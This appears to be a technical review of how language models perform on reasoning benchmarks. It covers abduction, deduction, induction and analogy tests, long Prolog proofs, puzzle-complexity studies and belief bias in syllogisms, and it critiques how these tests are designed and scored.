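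Forgetting probably explains part of the loss too. The version that lost the most, 18 points, was trained on everything except the easy region where the model had first learned the task. Four of the other five versions with significant losses also left that region out, losing one to five points. These models may have lost an old skill, which is different from failing to extend a new one. But one other version left out the easy region and lost nothing, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

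When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, as developers of reasoning models usually do, performance on abduction fell below its level before reinforcement learning in both versions they tried. Basing a fifth of the reward on the reasoning steps was enough to prevent this. Rewarding only the answer may therefore partly explain why existing models do so badly on these questions. The evidence is a little circular, though, because the test also marks the steps, and rewarding only the answer doesn't train a model to keep them in the required form.

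**Why analogy gained less over many attempts.** Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10% of the analogies on its first attempt and about 65% at least once in 128 attempts. Afterwards, most versions solved about 85% by either measure. Zhu and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that the model settles on one pattern of answering, so trying again no longer helps. On the other three kinds of inference, the two measures tended to rise together. Analogy's gain over many attempts, from 65% to 85%, is still considerable, though the researchers describe it as low. But most of the gain on the first attempt came from making the model reliable on analogies it could already solve occasionally.

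To test whether size helps, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with models of up to 1.02 billion parameters. Scores rose on all four kinds of inference between the smallest model, with 51 million parameters, and the largest: deduction from 46.6% to 65.5%, abduction from 20.7% to 33.5%, induction from 75.6% to 87.6%, and analogy from 85.4% to 96.2%. Abduction stayed last at every size, and also in two models with different designs that were about the same size as the main model. A billion parameters is still very small, so these results don't show whether abduction would catch up in a model hundreds of times larger.

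All these small models did best on analogy and third best on deduction, whereas GPT-5.4 did best on deduction and worse on analogy. So even with the same questions and scoring, which kinds of inference a model does best on depends on its training data.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may not appear in a second run. They don't consider their comparison with existing models fair, because their own models trained in this world while the others saw three examples per question. The stories also leave out most of what makes everyday reasoning hard, including vague language and the need for outside knowledge.

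### Comparisons of two or three kinds

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, used the same sentences to test deduction and abduction. For example, if everything in a bag was white and these balls were in the bag, it follows by deduction that these balls are white. Swapping the last two statements turns this into an abduction: these balls are white, so perhaps they were in the bag. The researchers wrote 216 problems of each kind. The answer options are a statement, its negation, and "neither", which is correct in half of the problems.

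Without examples, GPT-4 got 72% of the deductive problems right and 42% of the abductive ones. Always answering "neither" would have scored 50% on both. GPT-4 solved 83% of the abductive problems that had a good hypothesis, but none of the 108 where the correct answer was "neither".

In each of those 108 problems, one of the wrong options follows deductively from the premises. For example, if everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and these cakes were made there, the cakes must be spicy. But their being spicy doesn't explain why they were made there, so the correct answer is "neither". A model that picks "these cakes are spicy" has drawn a valid inference but misunderstood the question, which is a milder failing than being unable to find explanations. After eight solved examples, Llama 3 70B got 63% of these problems right, but GPT-4 still got only 3%. The study tested only GPT-3.5,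 GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, none of which is a large reasoning model.

In *LOGIDYNAMICS*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared how well models find a rule with how well they apply one. In one set of puzzles, a hidden function turns one list of numbers into another. Three models from 2024 wrote a correct function for 39% of the puzzles. When given the function, the same models worked out the right output 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call finding the function abduction, but going from examples to a general rule is normally called induction, so the 39% belongs with other papers' induction results.

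The large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 solved 69% and 77% of these puzzles, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 70% when it proposed five rules, picked the best and revised it up to five times. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on this task may therefore come from proposing and checking more hypotheses.

Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three studies published in 2025. Median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These figures are a rough guide at best. Each data point is a combination of a model, a method and a dataset, so one model can count many times, and nobody matched the datasets for difficulty or corrected the scores for guessing. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the medians are of little use for judging current ones. Salimi and colleagues advise caution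 and call for more studies that test the same models under comparable conditions.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order for deduction and abduction. The researchers asked ten models to break the arguments in the introductions of 70 scientific articles into single steps and label each as deductive, inductive or abductive. Three models then voted on whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Among steps in a valid format, nine of the ten models did better on abduction than on deduction. The averages across models were 62% for abduction, 56% for induction and 51% for deduction.

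This reversal probably arises because a deductive step has to guarantee its conclusion, while an abductive step only has to make it plausible. The judges could therefore accept a loose argument as abduction and reject it as deduction. The models also chose which steps to write, so they weren't answering the same questions. All three judges were among the ten models tested, although their joint verdicts agreed with human ones more than 88% of the time.

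### Why the rankings disagree

The table sets these results beside the examination scores from LogiEval. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Form of the answer | Deduction | Induction | Analogy | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations, seven models | Choice among options | 76 | 82 | 87 | 84 |
| Generated stories, GPT-5.4 | Written steps and answer | 83 | 74 | 62 | 27 |
| Generated stories, small model (1.02 billion parameters) trained on them | Written steps and answer | 66 | 88 | 96 | 34 |
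| Syllogistic forms, GPT-4 | Choice among three options | 72 | – | – | 42 |
| List puzzles, three models | Written rule or output | 90 | 39 | – | – |
| Pooled studies of 2025, median | Mixed | 80 | 29 | – | 42.5 |
| Scientific arguments, ten models | Written steps, judged by models | 51 | 56 | – | 62 |

Scores on abduction range from 27% for GPT-5.4 to 84% in the examinations, and scores on induction range from 29% to 88%. Several differences between the tests could explain these ranges.

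Every examination question came with answer options, which help a great deal when many answers are possible. When Zheng and colleagues tested six models on the same word analogies, average accuracy fell from 56% with options to 23% without them. Salimi and colleagues found a similar drop on medical cases. Given a list of diagnoses, the best model ranked the right one in its top three 99% of the time, but the best score was 63% when models had to name the diagnoses themselves. Some of the difference arises because models can guess from the options, and some because a sensible answer of their own may not be in the answer key.

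Removing the answer options can even reverse a ranking. On symbolic pattern puzzles, Zheng and colleagues compared answering directly with stating the rule first. With options, stating the rule first scored 38% and answering directly scored 29%. Without options, the scores were 11% and 19%. Multiple choice therefore probably accounts for much of the high scores for abduction and analogy in the examinations. But it doesn't explain the gap between deduction and abduction in the generated stories, where neither kind of question has options.

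**Scoring the steps.** Only the answer counts in the examinations, whereas Zhu and colleagues also mark the steps, and abduction requires more steps. For a chess piece with five events, a deductive solution lists six states. An abductive solution lists ten, because the model must give the states before and after each of the four remaining events and the missing one. If every state is equally likely to be wrong, a model that scores 83% on deduction should score about 73% on abduction. GPT-5.4 scored 27%, so the number of steps can't explain most of the difference between deduction and abduction.

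The form of the steps could matter much more. A model that reads the story forwards, notices the gap and names the missing event has solved the problem, but it fails unless it also writes the solution out backwards. Qwen2.5-72B's strange results suggest that such losses can be large. The most useful single addition to the study would be to mark the answers without the steps, which would show how large the losses are for GPT-5.4.

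**More than one answer can be acceptable.** A gift, a sale and an exchange all leave the chess piece in the same state, so the model can't work out from the piece's history alone which one is missing. Other parts of the story may help. For example, Charity later repairs the cane, which makes an exchange more likely than a gift. The marking program accepts any valid description of the same event, but it presumably doesn't treat a sale and a gift as the same event.

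This ambiguity can't explain most of the gap either. In three-quarters of the abductive questions, the missing item is an event, and four of the ten events in the worked example are gifts, sales or exchanges. If that share is typical, about 30% of all the abductive questions are affected. In the other quarter, the missing item is an initial fact, which may also be ambiguous because owning an object and having made it count as the same starting state. A model that got the affected 30% and this entire quarter wrong could still score 45%.

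Extra objects, or distractors, probably hurt abduction more than deduction, since each one adds states that could be mistaken for the missing link. The training experiment offers some support for this. Practice with distraction helped abduction about as much as practice with depth did, but it helped deduction less than depth did. Comparing abduction and deduction at the lowest level of distraction, where each story follows a single object, would test this further. If abduction is still far behind there, distractors aren't the main cause of the gap.

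**Familiarity** explains analogy's position quite well. Existing models had been trained on many word analogies before they were tested on LogiEval, and possibly on some of the same questions, because LogiEval comes from public practice material. They had no such training on Zhu and colleagues' stories, where they did much worse. A model with 107 million parameters beat GPT-5.4 on those analogies by about 20 points after training in the world of the stories, so the questions can't be very hard in themselves.

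Lack of practice doesn't explain the low scores on abduction. During reinforcement learning, the small models practised on six times as many abductive questions as analogies, yet they still scored more than 20 points lower on abduction than on any other kind of inference. The difficulty most likely comes from working backwards and writing the work down in the required form. Neither has much to do with weighing explanations, which is what most people mean by abduction. A model could fail to work backwards through a chess piece's history and still be good at judging whether a housemate or a burglar left the crumbs.

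## Generated proofs of increasing length

Zhu and colleagues' stories have at most ten events, but a program can generate deductive problems of almost any length. Researchers can then check whether accuracy falls slowly as steps are added, as it should for a system that applies rules. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) built such a test, ProLong, in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Its 2,400 problems require chains of up to 22 rules.

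### Working back from the query

ProLong uses Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Given a query, a Prolog interpreter works out whether it follows from them. The paper translates one problem into everyday terms, and a slightly shortened version has three rules and two facts:

- A system is approved for an employee if the system is authorised and the employee is verified.
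- An employee is verified if they have passed a background check.
- An employee has passed a background check if their identity is confirmed.
- The HR portal is authorised.
- Alice's identity is confirmed.

The query is whether the HR portal is approved for Alice. Backward chaining starts from the query and asks what would make it true:

1. By the first rule, the portal must be authorised and Alice must be verified. The portal's authorisation is a fact, which leaves Alice.
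2. By the second rule, Alice is verified if she has passed a background check.
3. By the third rule, she has passed one if her identity is confirmed, which is a fact. The query is therefore provable.

This proof has depth 3 because it chains three rules. If the query were about Bob, the search would end at "Bob's identity is confirmed", which isn't among the facts, so the query would be unprovable.

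The generator also starts from the query. It creates a rule for the query, usually with about two conditions, then a rule for each condition, until every branch ends in facts. At least one branch reaches the chosen depth, and the others stop at random points before it. To get an unprovable query for the same program, the generator copies the facts for different objects and changes one of them so that the proof fails. It then shuffles everything. The real problems use letters, as in "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Each conclusion has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules.

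Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All of them were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but at some depth beyond 10, most fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 did well through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to the greatest depth, scoring high until depth 16 and 67% at depth 20.

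### Twenty levels, four thousand checks

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Its score should be higher than that, because a model that makes an error on an unprovable query usually still answers "unprovable" correctly. If half the queries are provable, the expected score is about 91%, or (1 + 0.82)/2. GPT-5.5 scored far lower, at 67%, and the other models did worse.

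But a proof of depth 20 has far more than 20 steps, because most rules have several conditions, all of which the solver must establish. The median program at depth 20 contains 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts. The paper describes every rule and fact as necessary, but about half of the facts belong to the program's other query. That leaves about 4,255 conditions to check for a provable query, which agrees with the length of the interpreter's record of its work.

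The table compares two predictions with the average score of four openly available models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The first prediction assumes a 1% error for each level of depth, and the second a 0.4% error for each condition checked.

| Depth | Conditions to check | Observed score | Predicted, 1% per level | Predicted, 0.4% per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
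| 2 | 7 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 21 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 6 | 57 | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 8 | 119 | 84% | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | 229 | 70% | 95% | 70% |

The second prediction fits well, so a constant and quite low error rate would produce about the same apparent collapse. The number of conditions also doubles between depths 14 and 16, from about 750 to 1,560, which helps explain Claude Opus 4.7's sudden fall. GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 corresponds to one error in about 3,900 checks. A model with a 1% error rate per check would almost never complete such a proof correctly.

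A good fit doesn't prove that this is what happened. The observed scores average four models of very different ability, and some of the failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens before answering.

### The drift towards "unprovable"

Half of the queries at every depth are provable, but most models answer "unprovable" more often as depth increases. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that models effectively abandon long proofs and default to "unprovable".

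Small mistakes could cause the same drift even if the model never gives up. A proof needs all its conditions, so a model that overlooks a single fact will conclude that a provable query is unprovable. The opposite mistake should be much rarer, because the model would have to accept the one condition that the generator had left unmet.

A model can therefore often be right about an unprovable query by accident. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of them, but the summaries of its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 cases the summary cited a condition that could in fact be proved, in 15 it was vague, and in 14 there was only an answer. OpenAI keeps the full chain of thought private, and the model may have identified the missing fact even when the summary left it out, so 34 is a minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chain of thought is public, and it named the missing fact in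 only 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

GPT-5.5 gave wrong reasons about as often as its slip rate predicts. At one slip in 3,900 checks, a model working through a proof of depth 22 would find a gap that isn't there before reaching the real one about 47% of the time. Of the 55 summaries that identified a specific condition as unmet, 21 (38%) identified the wrong one. But slips of this kind don't explain why GPT-5.5 failed to reject 16 unprovable queries. It may have accepted some conditions without checking them.

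The length of the models' reasoning makes this quite likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, with about 5,600 conditions, that is fewer than four tokens per condition, which is too few to write each one down, so these models weren't writing out the whole proof.

### Depth or length of text?

Deeper programs are also longer, with the median rising from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. All of them fit easily within the models' advertised context limits, but their length could still cause errors. Depth and length are so closely correlated in ProLong (0.97) that the original results can't separate their effects.

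Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each. For the program about Alice, this would mean also asking whether she has passed a background check. They tested the same four open models on this version.

| Depth of query | Score, original programs | Score, programs of depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
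| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

Longer text and greater depth both reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell 14 points when a depth-0 query was moved into a longer program, and another 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 within the longer programs. In a statistical model of the results, a one-standard-deviation increase in text length cut the odds of a correct answer by about 42%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in depth cut them by about 30%.

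The effect of length in that statistical model is hard to interpret, because a longer program of the same depth usually has more branches, and so more conditions to check. The depth-0 result doesn't have this problem. A model only has to check whether one fact is in a list, so errors compounding over several steps can't explain the score of 86%, which is strangely low for a text of about 2,600 tokens, or perhaps five pages. Some of these failures may be missing answers, because the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens on programs of this size.

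### Output limits and tools

Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and the Qwen models 82,000. A higher limit would probably help the Qwen3.5 models. It would do less for the four models that stopped before 20,000 tokens, unless they also started to write more. The limit would then soon constrain them too, because 64,000 tokens is only 11 tokens per condition at depth 22. ProLong's deepest problems therefore can't be used to test whether a model could complete the proof if it wrote down every check.

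The models were not allowed to use tools. The SWI-Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second, and a model with access to the interpreter would only have to paste in the problems, which are already written in Prolog. Banning tools makes sense in a test of unaided reasoning, but ProLong therefore provides little evidence of what a model with a computer can do.

Writing code also helps with problems stated in ordinary language. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) tested this on logic grid puzzles, which use clues to establish facts such as who lives in each house and what they drink. On puzzles with four houses and four attributes, GPT-4o solved 72.5% by writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10% by answering directly. Neither is a large reasoning model.

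### ZebraLogic and the "curse of complexity"

Those puzzles come from *ZebraLogic*, an earlier test by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025). Their program fills a grid at random, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as the rest still allow only one solution. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which ranges from four for the smallest puzzles to more than 10¹⁷ for the largest.

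OpenAI's o1 solved 97% of the small puzzles but 42.5% of the largest ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98% to 28.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without long reasoning, solved 1% of the largest. Lin and colleagues called this decline the "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflects inherent limits on how language models reason.

The curse was partly temporary. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the official record as of June 2026 was 91.7%, compared with o1's 81%. The record holder, OpenAI's o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably understates what newer models can do.

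Lin and colleagues also found an early case of reasoning that stops getting longer as problems get harder. They measured a puzzle's difficulty by the number of conflicts, which are points where a standard solver runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its reasoning stopped lengthening beyond about 30 conflicts.

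### The Illusion of Thinking

A few months later, Apple researchers made a much stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

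On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models also began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues called the drop in accuracy a "complete accuracy collapse" and concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

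In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it.
- Long Tower of Hanoi solutions come close to the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
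- Several models could write a short program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version. They pointed out that models already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The second objection, about token limits, is much weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. In the revised Apple paper, the first illegal move with eight disks, which take 255 moves, typically came at around move 40, so lack of space didn't cause those failures.

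The program for 15 disks shows that the models could produce the algorithm. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they could have reproduced memorized code without deriving the solution. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for this reason.

### Reruns with later models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To make the output limit less of a constraint, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so the limit wasn't the main problem.

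On River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, though these take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty on this puzzle depended on how hard the solution was to find and hardly at all on its length.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They again found abrupt declines, often of more than 50%. They argue that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching, because genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually.

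This argument doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the algorithm but makes a random error on one move in a thousand, on average, would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A plot of these results against the number of disks would look like a collapse.

A constant error rate per move can't account for all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same error rate would make only about 6% of its eight-disk attempts fail within the first 40 moves, but they typically failed by then. The model's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

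### Short chains of nonsense words

Accuracy can fall even when chains are short. For *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, psychologists at Ghent University, wrote a program that generates problems about made-up words. For example, if COR is the same as WUG and WUG is the opposite of LOM, is COR the same as LOM? The battery has 13,640 problems, most with one to five relevant premises.

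OpenAI's open reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, scored at least 83% on every type of problem and close to 100% on most. On problems about sameness, difference and opposition, their accuracy fell by about ten percentage points as the number of premises rose from one to five. On the same problems, the accuracy of two Llama models that don't reason at length fell from nearly perfect to chance.

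On "more than" and "before", however, all four models stayed nearly perfect at every length, so the number of premises can't be the whole explanation. A chain of "more than" always keeps the same direction, whereas each "opposite" reverses the answer, so one mistake makes the answer wrong. Putting the premises in random order lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score by about five points on most types of problem and hardly affected the smaller model.

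Scores were lowest on analogies, but the answer key may be wrong there. In the key, "A is to B as B is to C" is true if A is more than B and B is more than C. A model could reasonably answer "no" because the two differences may not be equal.

### Slips, lost places or no procedure

Accuracy could decline with proof depth because the model uses the right procedure but makes occasional errors, because it fails to keep track of its position in a long text, or because it has no general procedure and succeeds only on proofs of sizes it has seen before.

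In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for slips with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then a list of words, and has to keep a running total of their numbers. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps with at least an even chance of making no mistake, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5's result implies one slip in about 3,000 steps, close to the rate that would explain GPT-5.5's score on ProLong.

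Slips aren't always independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without written reasoning made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, but reasoning models didn't. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists. They assume instead that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they change the output. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and falls quickly on longer ones, even though the model's way of reasoning hasn't changed. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried, but failed completely on one.

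If slips are the problem, checking each step should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one led by several votes. With a 1% error rate per answer and a four-vote lead, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 100 million. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error, and it did not need a reasoning model.

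Voting works only if the model is usually right at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this condition fails for a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers swap places. Most moves were easy, but a few went wrong more than half the time, and the hard moves differed from model to model. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved the puzzle every time for n = 14, never for n = 15, and 96% of the time for n = 16. Random slips can't produce that pattern, which looks more like the result of a procedure with gaps, even though the prompt included the full strategy. When the model also worked out the next several moves before committing to one, it succeeded every time for n = 15.

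On ProLong, slips best explain most of the decline. To stay accurate until depth 16, GPT-5.5 must have got through hundreds of checks on newly generated programs, which a model with no general procedure would be unlikely to do. Long text adds to the decline, but the follow-up experiment tested this only on four open models and fairly short programs. The stronger evidence against a robust procedure is the length of the models' reasoning. Someone who knew the method would have to write a lot to check 5,600 conditions, yet the reasoning of six of the eight models stopped getting longer or got shorter at greater depths. The two Qwen3.5 models kept writing more.

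A version of Meyerson and colleagues' method could distinguish between these explanations on ProLong. Each call to the model would check one condition against the whole program, with several votes per condition. If models then solved problems at depth 22, it would mean they had failed because they couldn't sustain a procedure they already have. If they still made the same mistakes on the same conditions, more votes wouldn't help, and the problem would be in the individual steps. Proof checkers already correct errors step by step in mathematics, where models have completed far longer proofs.

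## Syllogisms that set logic against belief

A model's mistakes on syllogisms may come from their content, because a syllogism has only two premises and the proof is too short to cause them. A model that judges an argument partly by whether its conclusion is true will accept some invalid arguments with true conclusions and reject some valid ones with false conclusions. Psychologists measured this tendency in people decades before language models existed.

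### The parts of a syllogism

Each statement in a syllogism relates two terms in one of four ways, which logicians label with letters.

| Type | Statement | In set notation |
|---|---|---|
| A | All S are P | S ⊆ P (everything in S is also in P) |
| E | No S are P | S ∩ P = ∅ (nothing is in both) |
| I | Some S are P | S ∩ P ≠ ∅ (something is in both) |
| O | Some S are not P | S \ P ≠ ∅ (something is in S but not in P) |

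S is the subject of the conclusion and P is its predicate. The premises connect them through a middle term, M, which does not appear in the conclusion. The major premise relates M to P, and the minor premise relates M to S. In "all birds have feathers, robins are birds, so robins have feathers", S is robins, P is things with feathers and M is birds.

M can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which gives four arrangements, known as figures.

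| Figure | Major premise | Minor premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M–P | S–M |
| 2 | P–M | S–M |
| 3 | M–P | M–S |
| 4 | P–M | M–S |

The argument about robins is in the first figure, and all three of its statements are of type A. Each of the three statements in a syllogism can be one of four types, and there are four figures, so there are 4³ × 4 = 256 forms. Only 24 are valid, and nine of those depend on the convention that "all S are P" implies that some S exist.

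### Crossing validity with belief

In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published experiments in which half of the arguments were valid and half were not, and each half included both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The examples below come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026). The last column shows how often people in the 1983 experiments accepted each kind of argument.

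| Kind | Example | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. | 10% |

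The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, so anyone who considered only the form would reject both.

Belief bias is accuracy where logic and belief agree (the first and last rows) minus accuracy where they conflict (the two middle rows). People were right 89.5% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 42.5% of the time when they conflicted, a bias of 47 percentage points.

Earlier language models had similar weaknesses. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that the content of syllogisms and other reasoning problems influenced models' answers much as it influences people's. The same year, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found that even the largest models in Google's PaLM 2 family made systematic errors and were sensitive to the order of the terms, which is irrelevant to validity. Neither study tested large reasoning models.

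### Fourteen models and 160 arguments

Poddar and colleagues started from 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each. One replaced the meaningful words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", one swapped the premises, and one did both. They asked 14 models whether each conclusion followed, using 12 combinations of prompt and sampling settings. Telling the models to think step by step made no measurable difference.

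Six models scored above 95%, and the four best were all reasoning models. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the bias each model would have shown if belief had no effect on its answers. That column and the share of invalid arguments accepted are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Belief bias (points) | Bias expected without any effect of belief |
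|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 98% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0% | 95% | 3% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92% | 0% | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 43% | 0% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −24.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16% | 2% | 46.9 | 42.9 |

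The average bias across all 14 models was 10.8 points, but most of this probably isn't caused by belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most valid arguments fell into the "conflict" group and most invalid ones into the "agree" group. A program that always answered "invalid", whatever the argument said, would get 78% of the "agree" group right and 26% of the "conflict" group, a bias of 52 points.

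Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program. Its bias of 47 points matches the human figure, but people accepted most of the believable invalid arguments, whereas Llama rejected nearly every argument. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite and accepted too many, which made its bias negative.

Across the 14 models, a general tendency to accept or reject syllogisms would produce an average bias of about 7 points, leaving about 4 points for belief. Some models do seem to have a belief bias. Kimi-K2-Instruct's measured bias was about 6 points larger than its other errors explain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's was about 10 points larger.

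The best models' remaining errors are nearly all rejections of valid arguments. The top four accepted few if any invalid arguments, even when the conclusions were believable. People in the 1983 experiments accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions most of the time.

Qwen3-Next's reasoning version did worse than its ordinary version, which scored 79.4%. The difference may be an artefact of how repeated answers were combined. When neither verdict had a majority, the procedure recorded "invalid", so a model that ran out of tokens before answering could appear to have rejected a valid argument.

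The nonsense and reordered versions test more directly whether a model's verdicts depend on logical form. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, compared with 89% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures need to be read alongside accuracy, though, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching verdicts on the ordinary and nonsense versions 92% of the time, mostly by rejecting both.

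Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, although the prompt asked only about validity. Their evidence is that the models' verdicts matched the believability of the conclusions only about 52% of the time. But validity and believability agree on just 82 of the 160 arguments, so a model that judged validity perfectly would have matched believability 51% of the time.

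### A competition that penalised bias

SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to this problem. Teams received 960 English syllogisms in varied wording, such as "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish". Their systems then had to judge whether new syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. Two of the four subtasks were in English and two covered twelve languages. One subtask in each pair added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the relevant ones.

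For the two subtasks without irrelevant premises, the score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, is the average of four differences in accuracy, ignoring their signs. Two compare believable with unbelievable arguments, among the valid ones and then among the invalid ones. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, among the believable ones and then among the unbelievable ones. The score therefore also penalises a system that answers "invalid" too often, whatever the content.

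At least nine teams scored a perfect 100 in English. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reduce each sentence to a standard form, so that "every bike is a type of vehicle" becomes "All A are B". A short program then found the middle term, worked out the figure and looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 with a table of those 24 forms.

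Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used mDeBERTa, a small network that classifies text, instead of a reasoning model. They trained it on thousands of syllogisms that a program had generated from the 256 forms.

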